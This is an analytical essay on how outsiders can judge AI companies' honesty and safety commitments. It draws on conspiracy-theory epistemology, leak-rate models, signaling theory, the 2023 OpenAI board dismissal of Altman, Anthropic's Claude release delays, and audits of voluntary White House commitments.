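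*How long has the theory gone without evidence?* Keeley calls a theory "mature" if it persists although no evidence for it has accumulated. His main example was a theory about the Oklahoma City bombing that was only four years old at the time, and Dentith thinks that may have been too soon to judge. A theory's age matters only to the extent that somebody has looked for evidence. Three months of thorough investigation that finds nothing could count against the theory more than five years in which nobody examined the two companies' messages.

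### What a suspicion permits

A theory that does badly on one of these questions may still be true, so Dentith distinguishes between weak and strong suspicion. People have a weak suspicion when they notice a troubling feature, such as the theory being old but still lacking evidence, and haven't investigated it. They may treat the theory as unjustified for now and spend their time on more plausible ones, but they aren't entitled to call it false. They have a strong suspicion when they have investigated and found that the feature does count against the theory. They may then conclude that the theory is unjustified or even false.

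Doubting that two companies secretly arranged a quarrel doesn't justify believing their own account of it, which needs separate evidence. If the suspicion of a dinner agreement is weak, an editor with one reporter to spare could reasonably decide not to investigate. But the editor would need more than the weakness of that suspicion to publish an article saying that the quarrel was genuine. For example, one company might have provoked it without the other's consent.

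Noordhof thinks Dentith concludes too little from the suspicious features. Both philosophers would advise someone who can't investigate not to believe the theory yet, but they differ once a little evidence turns up in its favor. Noordhof would require that evidence to overcome a hurdle first, which can be represented in Bayes's rule as a lower prior, while Dentith would judge the theory by the evidence for and against it.

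Dentith allows that two or more suspicious features together can justify a strong suspicion, but only if the features are independent, and often they aren't. For example, a theory may look suspicious because it has gone years without evidence and because no participant has come forward. Both observations may rest on the same silence, which should then be counted only once.

### How much does silence prove?

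People often dismiss a supposed plot by saying that someone would have talked. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this argument into a formula. If N people know a secret, and each has a probability p of exposing it in a given year, by accident or on purpose, then the chance L that it comes out within t years is:

L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N people keep the secret for a year, so 1 minus that term is the chance that at least one doesn't. Grimes uses the result as the average number of leaks per year. He assumes that leaks happen independently, so the exponential gives the chance of at least one leak in t years. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) later fixed the version for groups that shrink as members die or leave. In the original, the chance that a secret had already come out could fall over time, which is impossible.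 The formula for groups of constant size didn't change.

Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM internet surveillance program; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic science. For PRISM, he counted the agency's whole staff of 30,000 over six years and assumed that exposure had become at least 50% likely by the end. This gives a leak rate of 4.09 in a million per person per year. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gives a rate of 2.45 in 10,000, about 60 times as high.

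The table applies both rates to a plot that 20 people know about and one that 5,000 know about, and adds a much higher rate for comparison.

| Chance that each person exposes the secret in a year | Exposure within a year, 20 people | Exposure within a year, 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000409% (Grimes's low rate) | 0.008% | 2.0% |
| 0.0245% (Grimes's high rate) | 0.5% | 51% |
| 1% (illustrative) | 17% | 63% |

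The last figure is too low because the formula never gives a one-year chance above 63%, however many people know. If each of 5,000 people had a 1% chance of talking, at least one of them would almost certainly talk.

Grimes based his conclusions on the low rate to be generous to conspirators. Even at that rate, a faked moon landing would have had a 95% chance of coming out within four years if all 411,000 people working for NASA had known about it. But at the same rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with only a 5% chance of exposure. For 20 people at two AI companies, the low rate gives almost no reason to expect a leak. Grimes meant the rate as a minimum, though, so it doesn't show that their secret would be safe.

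An outsider can learn more from silence when a leak was more likely. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 2% chance that a quarrel was staged, and a year then passes without a leak. If 20 people would have known and Grimes's high rate is right, the probability falls only to 1.99%. If 5,000 people would have known, it falls to 1%. For the silence of 20 people to have the same effect, each would need about a 6% chance of talking within a year, more than 200 times Grimes's high rate.

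A rate that high is not absurd for an AI company. Its employees usually risk their jobs and shares by talking, rather than prison as intelligence staff do, and they can often find work at a rival. But the shares may be worth millions, and the few people an executive would trust with a plot are probably the least likely to talk. Anyone who argues that someone would have talked therefore needs a leak rate from similar companies rather than one from the National Security Agency.

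According to Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Dentith objects to Grimes's choice of cases because the formula describes leaks by conspirators, but the people who exposed these three scandals had not taken part in them. Edward Snowden, for example, discovered the surveillance and objected to it. Hagen answers on Grimes's behalf that all three people were at least insiders at the institutions concerned. Dentith's other objection is harder to answer. Grimes counted nearly all of an institution's employees, but only a few of them may know the whole secret. If 300 people knew about PRISM instead of 30,000, Grimes's own method would give a leak rate 100 times as high. A conspiracy of twenty people would then still have only a 0.8% chance of exposure in a year.

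Hagen's other objections suggest that plots may be easier to keep secret than Grimes estimated. Grimes studied only plots that came to light, so his leak rates may be too high for plots in general. Leaks also don't always expose a secret. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data, but his allegation had little effect. Snowden succeeded seven years later because he had proof. Hagen also cites David Coady's point that many plots need only temporary secrecy. If two companies staged a quarrel to help a share sale, they would have to keep the staging secret for only a few weeks.

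### Testing the questions on OpenAI's board crisis

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and said he had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with it. The directors gave no examples. When Altman returned five days later, three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

Outsiders spent that week guessing at the real reason for the dismissal. Many thought it was a revolt by directors who wanted to slow the company down for safety. Others suspected a hidden breakthrough, especially after Reuters reported on November 22 that researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery, known as Q*. The events could also have supported theories about a secret arrangement. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues within days, so it might have planned the crisis to acquire OpenAI's staff. Altman returned with a friendlier board, so he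 might have staged his own dismissal. It was also possible that the board had told the truth about its reason.

Much of the later evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in 2024, accusing Altman, OpenAI and others of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors, testified at the trial in May 2026. He said he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. At the board's request, he had also prepared a 52-page document about Altman's behavior, according to the business newspaper CTech. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said in recorded testimony that Altman was at times deceptive with her and others. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times,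 2026) quotes her as saying that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

This testimony supports the board's stated reason, but it came out in a hostile lawsuit. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used it to attack Altman's credibility. OpenAI argued that Musk was mainly trying to undermine a competitor. Musk's side had no reason to call witnesses who found Altman honest. Two facts still make Sutskever's account more credible. He wrote his document before Musk sued, so he can't have written it for the trial. He also held OpenAI shares worth around $7 billion when he testified, which gave him a reason not to damage the company.

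The theory of a revolt over safety was partly right. A law firm reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, and the company reported in March 2024 that the cause was a loss of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. But Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in a 2024 interview that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. She had clashed with him over a paper she co-wrote on how companies signal their intentions. If her account is right, the directors felt misled about safety, among other subjects, even if they weren't trying to halt a particular model. The law firm's finding also counts against the theory that a frightening breakthrough led to the dismissal, although OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

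Even from what outsiders knew that week, it was hard to see how Microsoft could have arranged the crisis. The company stood to gain, but it had no seat on the board. It would have had to persuade four directors to provoke a crisis that might destroy their own organization, and then hide its role. This was reason to doubt the theory of a Microsoft plot slightly, but not to call it false.

Evidence from the trial counts against the theory that Altman staged his own dismissal. Fortune (2026) reports that while he was out of the job, he texted Murati to ask whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." If he had arranged it all, he would have been much less likely to need to ask. For the theory to be true, the directors must also have agreed to their own defeat, and Sutskever must have kept up the pretense under oath. Together, these points justify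 a strong suspicion that the theory is false.

The board's stated reason did well on the question about new discoveries. If the directors had lost trust in Altman's honesty, they probably had complaints on record from before the dismissal that outsiders couldn't yet see. Sutskever's 52 pages were such a record.

The dismissal was a conspiracy in the philosophers' broad sense, since a small group planned it in secret. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the board acted, yet the announcement surprised the public and most of the staff. Anyone who heard a rumor of the plan in October 2023 and dismissed it because they thought someone would have talked would have been wrong. Even if each person had a 1% chance of exposing a secret in a given year, a group of five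 would have only about a 5% chance of exposure that year.

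## Judging whether an action is too costly to fake

An AI company can mislead people about its intentions just by copying what a responsible company would do, if it gains more from the act than it loses. The economist Michael Spence worked out when such copying is worthwhile for job applicants, who also have trouble being believed.

### Why a diploma can be convincing

Employers can see applicants' education but not how productive they will be, and all applicants have a reason to praise themselves. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined two groups of applicants, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive group 1, in money and effort, and the more productive group half as much. In the example, education doesn't make anyone more productive.

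Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who studied would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is worse than the 1 they would get without studying. A more productive applicant who studied would end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better. Only the more productive applicants study, so employers see their belief about education confirmed and keep paying the same wages. Economists say such a signal separates, because only one type of sender sends it.

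Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would work. If employers asked for only 0.8 units, the less productive applicants would study too, since 2 − 0.8 is more than 1, and employers couldn't use education to tell the two types apart. If employers asked for more than 2 units, nobody would study.

The result depends on what Spence called a critical assumption, that the signal costs more for less productive applicants. If education cost all applicants the same, they would all make the same choice, however high the cost.

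### When a pause separates companies and when it doesn't

Suppose an AI company can pause work on a new model. Any company that pauses would lose 130 in business and gain 100 in trust from customers, recruits and officials. A company that is indifferent to safety would end up 30 worse off, so it keeps working. A sincere company also values the added safety at 70, so it would end up 40 better off and pauses. Anyone who knows these figures and sees the pause can conclude that the company is sincere.

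If the trust becomes worth 150, perhaps because the company is about to sell shares, the indifferent company gains 20 by pausing, so it pauses too. Outsiders then learn nothing from the pause, even though it costs the same as before. The pause separates the two companies only while the trust is worth more than 60, the sincere company's net cost of pausing, and less than 130, the indifferent company's net cost.

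An action therefore helps tell the two types of company apart when the reward falls between their net costs. The size of the cost alone shows very little, as the last two rows of this table illustrate.

| Act | Business lost | Value of the safety to a sincere company | Trust earned | Sincere company's result | Indifferent company's result | Who does it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 130 | 70 | 100 | +40 | −30 | Sincere only |
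| Same pause before a share sale | 130 | 70 | 150 | +90 | +20 | Both |
| Long pause with great publicity | 1,000 | 70 | 1,100 | +170 | +100 | Both |
| Small fix that few people notice | 10 | 7 | 5 | +2 | −5 | Sincere only |

People who apply Spence's theory sometimes overlook whether a signal would have a net cost for a company faking it. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), which is about companies' environmental claims, sorts signals by how much they cost, contrasting refitted factories with net-zero pledges. That is a reasonable start, but a refit that pays for itself in lower energy bills would appeal to a company with no interest in the climate. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) is more exact, saying that signaling requires behavior with "real net costs when faked".

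Even a pause that only the sincere company would choose shows just the minimum value that company places on safety. The pause loses it 130 in business but earns it trust worth 100, so it must value the added safety at 30 or more. It might still refuse a pause with a net loss of 200.

Outsiders also rarely know what trust is worth to a company. Suppose they consider every value from 50 to 150 equally likely. A sincere company pauses if the value is above 60, and an indifferent one pauses if it is above 130, so their chances of pausing are 90% and 20%. The likelihood ratio is 4.5, so seeing a pause should raise an outsider's confidence in the company's sincerity from 20% to 53%. If a share sale shifts the range to between 100 and 200, the sincere company always pauses and the indifferent one has a 70% chance of pausing. A pause should then raise the same outsider's confidence from 20% to only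 26%.

In Spence's model, employers hire many people and see how each one performs, so they would soon stop paying extra for diplomas if unproductive applicants started getting them. The public has only a dozen or so leading AI companies to learn from and may wait years for a crisis that reveals which of them meant what they said, so it could keep rewarding an uninformative pause for a long time. On the other hand, an AI company makes promises to the same audience every year, so it has more to lose if people catch it in a lie than Spence's applicants, who look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honesty.

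### What companies can convey with words alone

Publishing a safety pledge takes almost no money or effort. If a company can also break the pledge without penalty, economists call it cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied talk between a well-informed sender and a receiver who knows the sender has interests of its own. They found that talk can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer.

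A message conveys nothing when its sender wants the same response whatever the truth is. Wolitzky (2024) describes this case in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory. The sender will choose whichever message gets that response, so a sensible listener ignores them all, which game theorists call babbling. The statement "We put safety first" has this problem, because sincere and indifferent companies both want people to believe it.

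Talk can be informative if the two sides want partly the same thing. Suppose the danger of a new model is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows the figure. Officials want precautions that match the danger. The company also wants precautions, since an accident would hurt it, but it always wants them 0.1 lower than officials do. If officials took the company's reports at face value, the company would understate every figure by 0.1, so it can't credibly report an exact number.

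But the company can credibly say "low" or "high". The formula in Wolitzky's lecture gives a dividing line of 0.7. Officials who hear "low" set precautions at 0.35, the middle of the range from 0 to 0.7, and those who hear "high" set them at 0.85. A company whose model is exactly at 0.7 would like precautions of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the two answers. It prefers to say "low" if its model is less dangerous than that and "high" if it is more dangerous.

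The company can credibly distinguish three levels of danger if the gap between what it and officials want shrinks to 0.05, but none if the gap grows to 0.25. A company's warning about its own product also deserves more attention than a reassurance, because "high" in the example narrows the danger to the top 30% of the range, while "low" could mean anything in the bottom 70%. This holds only if the company wants fewer precautions than officials do. A company that wants a law to burden its rivals might exaggerate the danger.

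Comparisons can be informative even if the speaker's general claims aren't. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and doesn't care which one the buyer takes. The seller can't credibly say that both are excellent, but has no reason to lie about which is better. A buyer who hears which is better buys two-thirds of the time, up from half. Similarly, an AI company that would call all its models safe may honestly say which of two equally profitable models is riskier.

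Ethical principles are harder to interpret because they may have several audiences. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) points out that they can be part of several signaling games at once and still be "completely useless" as signals of how the company will behave. For example, the staff who wrote the principles may be sincere but have no say over the release schedule.

### Four ways to put a price on a promise

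A promise is more credible when breaking it would hurt whoever made it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) described two ways state leaders can make their threats and promises credible. They can tie their hands, usually by making a public commitment that voters would punish them for abandoning, or they can sink costs by spending money at the start, for example on mobilizing troops. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, though he acknowledged that the reasoning behind this result does not seem to apply in every real case.

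Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two types of costly signal differ in both when the sender incurs the cost and whether it depends on what happens later. The sender incurs sunk costs immediately, whatever happens later, but with tied hands incurs the cost later and only after breaking the promise. Varying these separately gives two more types, which Quek named installment costs and reducible costs. The table gives an invented AI example of each.

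| | The company pays whether or not it keeps its promise | The cost depends on whether it keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Pays now | **Sunk cost:** it gives $200 million to independent safety researchers, with no conditions | **Reducible cost:** it deposits $200 million with a third party, and gets the money back if auditors confirm that it ran the tests it promised |
| Pays later | **Installment cost:** it signs a ten-year contract for outside inspections that it cannot cancel | **Tied hands:** it signs contracts that entitle customers to refunds if it releases a model that failed a promised test |

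Reducible costs also include preparations that make a promise easier to keep. In Quek's examples, from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States evacuated military families from its base in Cuba, and Soviet intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Both steps would have made a war less painful, which made the American threat to fight easier to believe, even though neither would have helped to win a battle. An AI company does something similar if it builds the means to withdraw a model quickly and moves its customers to contracts that allow for it. Keeping a promise to withdraw a dangerous model would then cost it less.

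Most real signals combine several types. When a country builds a military base to show that it will defend an ally, Quek counts the construction as a sunk cost and the upkeep as an installment cost. Installment costs and tied hands are weaker evidence if the sender can stop paying or withdraw the commitment. For example, Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that Anthropic had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model.

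Any of these mechanisms can fail if the reward for faking is large enough. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They warn that an aggressive government might accept the losses that come with looking restrained, wait until AI had made it dominant, and then break its word. An AI company could reason the same way. Suppose the indifferent company in the pause example believes that pausing gives it a 5% chance of avoiding a strict law, and that avoiding the law would be worth 1,000. Pausing is then worth another 50 on average, or 150 in total, so the company pauses too.

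Patell and Guest also warn that intentions change, because new people take charge and existing leaders change their aims. Having power may also change their aims. Even a signal that identifies a sincere company today may not predict how it will behave with new owners or a much larger lead.

### Do people respond to costly signals as the theory predicts?

Quek tested the four mechanisms in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults, whom he recruited online. All of them read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person saw one type of signal with a cost of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). These were the average ratings:

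| Type of signal | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A threat with a low cost was no more credible than a free one, except when X could recover the cost by carrying out the threat. Quek suggests that people may see a small payment as a sign that the sender was unwilling to pay more. A high cost clearly made the threat more credible with sunk and reducible costs, and somewhat more credible with tied hands. For installment costs, the difference between 0 and 10 was small enough to be due to chance.

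When the cost was 0, all four versions described a threat that cost X nothing under any circumstances, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone made a difference of more than a point. At a cost of 10, reducible costs and tied hands did about equally well. The ratings therefore don't show that reducible costs are the most persuasive.

The experiment also measured only what people believed. There was no fact about whether X was bluffing, and participants didn't know what X stood to gain, so they couldn't judge whether a bluffer would pay the same price. Quek's *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016) had used games that randomly gave some senders high resolve. The signal cost 2 on the same scale of 10, which in theory was enough to separate these senders from the rest. They were more likely to pay for it, so paying was real evidence of resolve. But receivers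 backed down as often without the payment as with it, which shows that people can ignore a good signal as well as believe a bad one.

Professional politicians respond to costly signals. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment with members of Israel's Knesset. Both tying hands and sinking costs affected how resolved the politicians thought a country was, as they did with the general public. But how credible a politician found a signal depended on their views on foreign policy rather than on their military or political experience. If people judge AI companies similarly, how credible a legislator finds a company's signals may depend less on their years of dealing with industry than on whether they already favor regulation.

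There is also evidence that people believe bad news more readily than good. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment with a representative sample of the US public, found that people took the mobilization of a small part of an army as a credible sign of aggression but didn't regard the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. This is partly reasonable, since a hostile country has more to gain from seeming friendly than a friendly one has from seeming hostile. The same is true of AI companies, which have more reason to fake caution than carelessness.

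### *Decoding Intentions* and the first delay of Claude

In October 2023, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper for CSET, a Georgetown University research center on security and technology. They wrote mainly for governments, but one of their three case studies was about companies. They listed public commitments to test AI models as an example of tied hands, and large investments in testing facilities as an example of sunk costs. Their installment costs included long-term verification of AI systems and tools to account for the chips in data centers. They classed investment in models that are easier to interpret as a reducible cost.

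*Decoding Intentions* defines costly signals as acts that penalize the sender if it backs down. This fits tied hands but not sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not it backs down. The paper's categories also describe how a company bears a cost, but not whether an indifferent company would bear it too. For instance, an interpretable model may be easier to repair and to sell to banks, in which case an indifferent company would also want one. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that not all signals are intentional.

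The case study on companies compared OpenAI with Anthropic. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a "system card", a long account of the model's risks and how the company tested for them. The paper concluded that researchers liked the card but that it did less to show OpenAI's commitment to safety, because ChatGPT's release four months earlier had overshadowed it. ChatGPT created a sense of urgency at rival companies, and Google set up a "green lane" to get products through its reviews faster. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* describes the paper as criticizing the "race to the bottom" on safety that ChatGPT may have triggered.

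Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similarly capable. Imbrie and his co-authors thought this made its commitment to safety more credible, because Anthropic had given up possible revenue to avoid a frantic race. They classified the lost revenue as an installment cost. That is only partly right, since Anthropic had not bound itself to wait and could have ended the delay at any time. The lasting cost was the risk that a rival would win customers permanently.

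Amodei later gave a similar explanation in a podcast interview that NDTV reported in February 2026. He said Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT, and didn't release it for fear of starting an arms race. He called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic probably lost the lead in the consumer market as a result, while the world probably gained a few months.

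But Amodei was describing the cost as it looked in 2026. The delay is evidence of Anthropic's intentions only to the extent that the company expected to lose something when it decided to wait. In 2022 no chatbot had yet attracted a mass market, and even OpenAI introduced ChatGPT as a fairly modest "research preview". A company that expected few customers would have given up little by waiting. Amodei's explanation partly answers this objection. A product that nobody noticed wouldn't have started an arms race, so if Anthropic's leaders feared one, they probably expected the product to attract attention, and perhaps customers.

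Anthropic could also have wanted to avoid a race out of self-interest. It was a young company, and a contest of speed and spending would have favored much larger rivals such as Google. Its leaders may have sincerely feared the dangers of a race and also known they could easily lose one.

Another possibility is that Claude wasn't ready. Anthropic released it in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT. The race had already started by then, so the wish not to start one can't explain those months. Anthropic may have needed them to test the model, find enough computing power or turn a research system into a product, and any of these could also explain part of the earlier delay. Amodei also said a couple of other companies could see how powerful such models were. None of them released a comparable chatbot to the general public before OpenAI did, so waiting doesn't seem to have been unusual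 in 2022.

Few people outside the industry knew in 2022 that Claude existed, so Anthropic earned little public trust at the time by delaying its release. This counts in Anthropic's favor, because an indifferent company is unlikely to have delayed a product to impress people who didn't know about it, although it might still have hoped to impress recruits or investors in private.

The delay is modest evidence of sincerity. Suppose that 70% of companies willing to give up substantial profit for safety would have waited in Anthropic's position, and 40% of other companies. The likelihood ratio is then 1.75, and an outsider who was 20% confident that Anthropic was in the first group should become 30% confident. Internal forecasts from 2022 could change this greatly. If they showed that Anthropic's leaders expected to lose a large market by waiting, perhaps only 10% of the other companies would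 have done the same. The ratio would then be 7, and the outsider's confidence should rise to 64%. If the forecasts showed that nobody expected Claude to sell, the delay would be almost no evidence of sincerity.

Anthropic held back another model in April 2026, when demand for such products was no longer in doubt. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners, because the model was so capable at cyberattacks. The expected loss of sales was clearer than in 2022, but so was the benefit, since the announcement also advertised the most capable model Anthropic had ever made. An indifferent company might have restricted the model too, for fear of being blamed for a wave of hacking. Because the larger sacrifice came with a larger reward, it isn't necessarily better evidence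 of Anthropic's intentions.

### Altman's objection

The paper appeared a few weeks before Toner and her fellow OpenAI directors dismissed Altman. In an email that The New York Times saw, Altman complained that the paper seemed to criticize OpenAI's work on safety while praising Anthropic's, and wrote that he had reprimanded Toner for it. Futurism reports that he thought the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating a leak of users' data.

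That worry could have been sincere, because a regulator might well quote a director who had criticized her own company. Others, including the pseudonymous writer Gwern, saw a struggle for power. Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quotes, argued that the paper was a pretext, and that removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority he could use to choose new directors. The Decoder cites a report in The New Yorker that Altman set board members against each other to force her out. Altman would probably have complained about the paper under either explanation, so his email does little to show which is right. An attempt to remove Toner would be better evidence of a pretext, but The New Yorker's account of it came from an unnamed source.

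Altman's motives don't affect whether the paper was right about Claude, but Toner's position affects how far readers should trust its comparison. A director is normally inclined to flatter her own company, so criticism from her deserves more weight than the same criticism from a competitor. It deserves less if she had already lost confidence in the company's management.

### A checklist for costly acts

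When an AI company appears to make a sacrifice for safety, an outsider can ask five things about it:

- **Who pays?** A company that restricts a free product may be passing most of the cost on to its users. Executives who give up company revenue may lose little of their own money.
- **When do they pay?** Money that the company has already spent is a certain cost. If it has promised to spend money over ten years, it may stop after two.
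- **Can the company undo it?** It can end a pause in a day, but it may never win back customers who left during the pause.
- **What does it gain?** The gains may include publicity, recruits, lighter regulation, or time to finish a product that wasn't ready. The outsider should estimate them as they looked when the company made the decision.
- **Would an indifferent company do the same?** If it would be about as likely to act this way as a sincere one, the act should barely change anyone's opinion, however much it cost.

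## Checking promises against later conduct

A promise requires almost nothing of an AI company until keeping it would delay a product or use computing power that the company wants for something else. Outsiders can then compare what the company does with what it said. This comparison needs care because companies reword their promises, often decide for themselves whether a promise's conditions have been met, and publish only some of the evidence.

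### How to audit a promise

Suppose a company announces that it will not release dangerous models without strong safeguards. To tell whether it has kept that promise, outsiders need to know what counts as "dangerous" and "strong". The table lists five things to find out, with invented answers.

| Question | An answer that leaves the company free | An answer that holds it to its word |
|---|---|---|
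| What exactly did it promise? | "Strong safeguards" | Safeguards that hired testers could not get around in 500 hours |
| Who can change the promise? | The chief executive, at any time | The board, after 90 days' public notice |
| What triggers it? | The company concludes that a model is dangerous | The model scores above 60% on a named test |
| Who checks? | The company's own staff | An auditor the company cannot dismiss |
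| What does a breach cost? | A few days of bad publicity | Refunds to customers, or a fine |

An outsider should save a copy of a company's promises on the day they are published, since the company may later replace the wording, and then find out which promises have come due. Suppose a company has made 20 promises. Twelve were to do things it already did or would have done anyway, and it did them. Six depended on conditions that never arose. Only two required a real sacrifice, and the company kept one and broke the other. It can truthfully say that it has broken one promise in 20, but only the last two show how it behaves when safety requires a real sacrifice, and it broke one of those.

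Companies can also weaken a promise before it comes due. A company that does this a month before it would have had to act hasn't technically broken the promise, but an outsider predicting its future conduct should treat the change much like a breach, because the company avoided the sacrifice either way. The same change would be weaker evidence if the company made it years before any model came near the threshold.

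### Why a sincere promise may not last

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan to announce but no longer the best one to follow when the time comes. In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a flood plain. A government that doesn't want people to build there announces that it won't pay for flood defenses. But once the houses are built, protecting them is worth the money, so the government builds the defenses. People who foresee this ignore the announcement and build.

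A promise to pause can fail in the same way. Suppose the promise earns a company trust worth 50, and there is a 20% chance that it will one day have to pause and lose 130. The average loss is 26, so the company gains by promising even if it fully intends to pause. When the time comes to pause, it has already enjoyed most of the trust, and it would lose only 40 in reputation by breaking its word, against 130 by pausing. It breaks its word, although its values haven't changed and it has learned nothing that it couldn't have expected. To make the promise last, it would have needed to bind itself in advance to an extra penalty of more than 90 for breaking its word, so that pausing would be the smaller loss.

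A company may also have a good reason to drop a promise, for instance if it discovers that the test in the promise measures the wrong thing. To tell the two situations apart, an outsider can ask whether the company's stated reason is something it already knew when it made the promise.

### Why a good record on cheap promises shows little

In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), Joel Sobel modeled how senders earn trust. A receiver relies on a series of reports from a sender who may be a friend with the same aims or an enemy with opposite aims. After each round, the receiver finds out whether the report was true. Some rounds matter more than others.

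Suppose there are four rounds, with stakes of 1, 1, 1 and 10. An enemy who lies in the first round gains 1, but the receiver stops listening and the enemy loses the chance to gain 10 later. So the enemy does better by telling the truth three times and lying in the fourth round. A friend also tells the truth three times, so the receiver reaches the most important round without knowing whether the sender is a friend or an enemy. In Sobel's full model, an enemy sometimes lies earlier, so each true report earns a little trust, which makes the eventual lie more profitable.

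Suppose a sincere AI company keeps 98% of its promises that require little sacrifice and an indifferent one keeps 95%, since both want a good reputation. An outsider who is 20% confident that a company is sincere should become only 25% confident after seeing it keep ten of these promises in a row. Now suppose a sincere company has an 80% chance of keeping a promise that requires a large sacrifice, and an indifferent one has a 10% chance. Seeing the company keep one such promise should raise the same outsider's confidence from 20% to 67%.

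An outsider learns more when a company breaks an easy promise than when it keeps one. In this example, an indifferent company has a 5% chance of breaking such a promise, compared with 2% for a company that cares, so one lapse should lower the outsider's confidence that the company cares from 20% to 9%.

Even a long record of kept promises is a poor guide if an indifferent company comes to expect its next model to put it permanently ahead of its rivals. Like the aggressive government that Patell and Guest describe, it could then break its promises without suffering much for it.

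### What companies did after promising the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased models from theft and report publicly on their models' limits. The government set up no way to check whether the companies kept their promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues later tried to check from outside in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

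The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company had tested its model internally and whether it had a program to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if its own public documents, as of December 31, 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

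The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The average for protecting models from theft was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it.

A company can score low without having broken its word. The companies had not promised to publish evidence for most of the commitments, and a company may keep quiet about its security for fear of helping thieves. Suppose an outsider is 60% confident that a company protects its models well, and thinks that half of the companies that do so, and all of those that don't, would publish nothing about it. If the company publishes nothing, the outsider's confidence should fall to 43%, which is not low enough to conclude that the models are unprotected.

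High scores can mislead too. The average score for labeling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that made no models for generating them got full marks. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for steps in the right direction even where a company also did the opposite. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

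The scores on individual questions fit Sobel's model fairly well. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, and only Anthropic disclosed a program to detect insider threats. The study can't show how much any company's promise changed its behavior. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report about six months after making a commitment, partly so that outsiders can see what they did because of it.

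### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more specific promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic based on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required stronger safeguards than the one below. Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models became more capable faster than it could build the safeguards. It expected the requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints". In a footnote, it added that it would not be acceptable for its own models to be dangerous just because other companies' models were.

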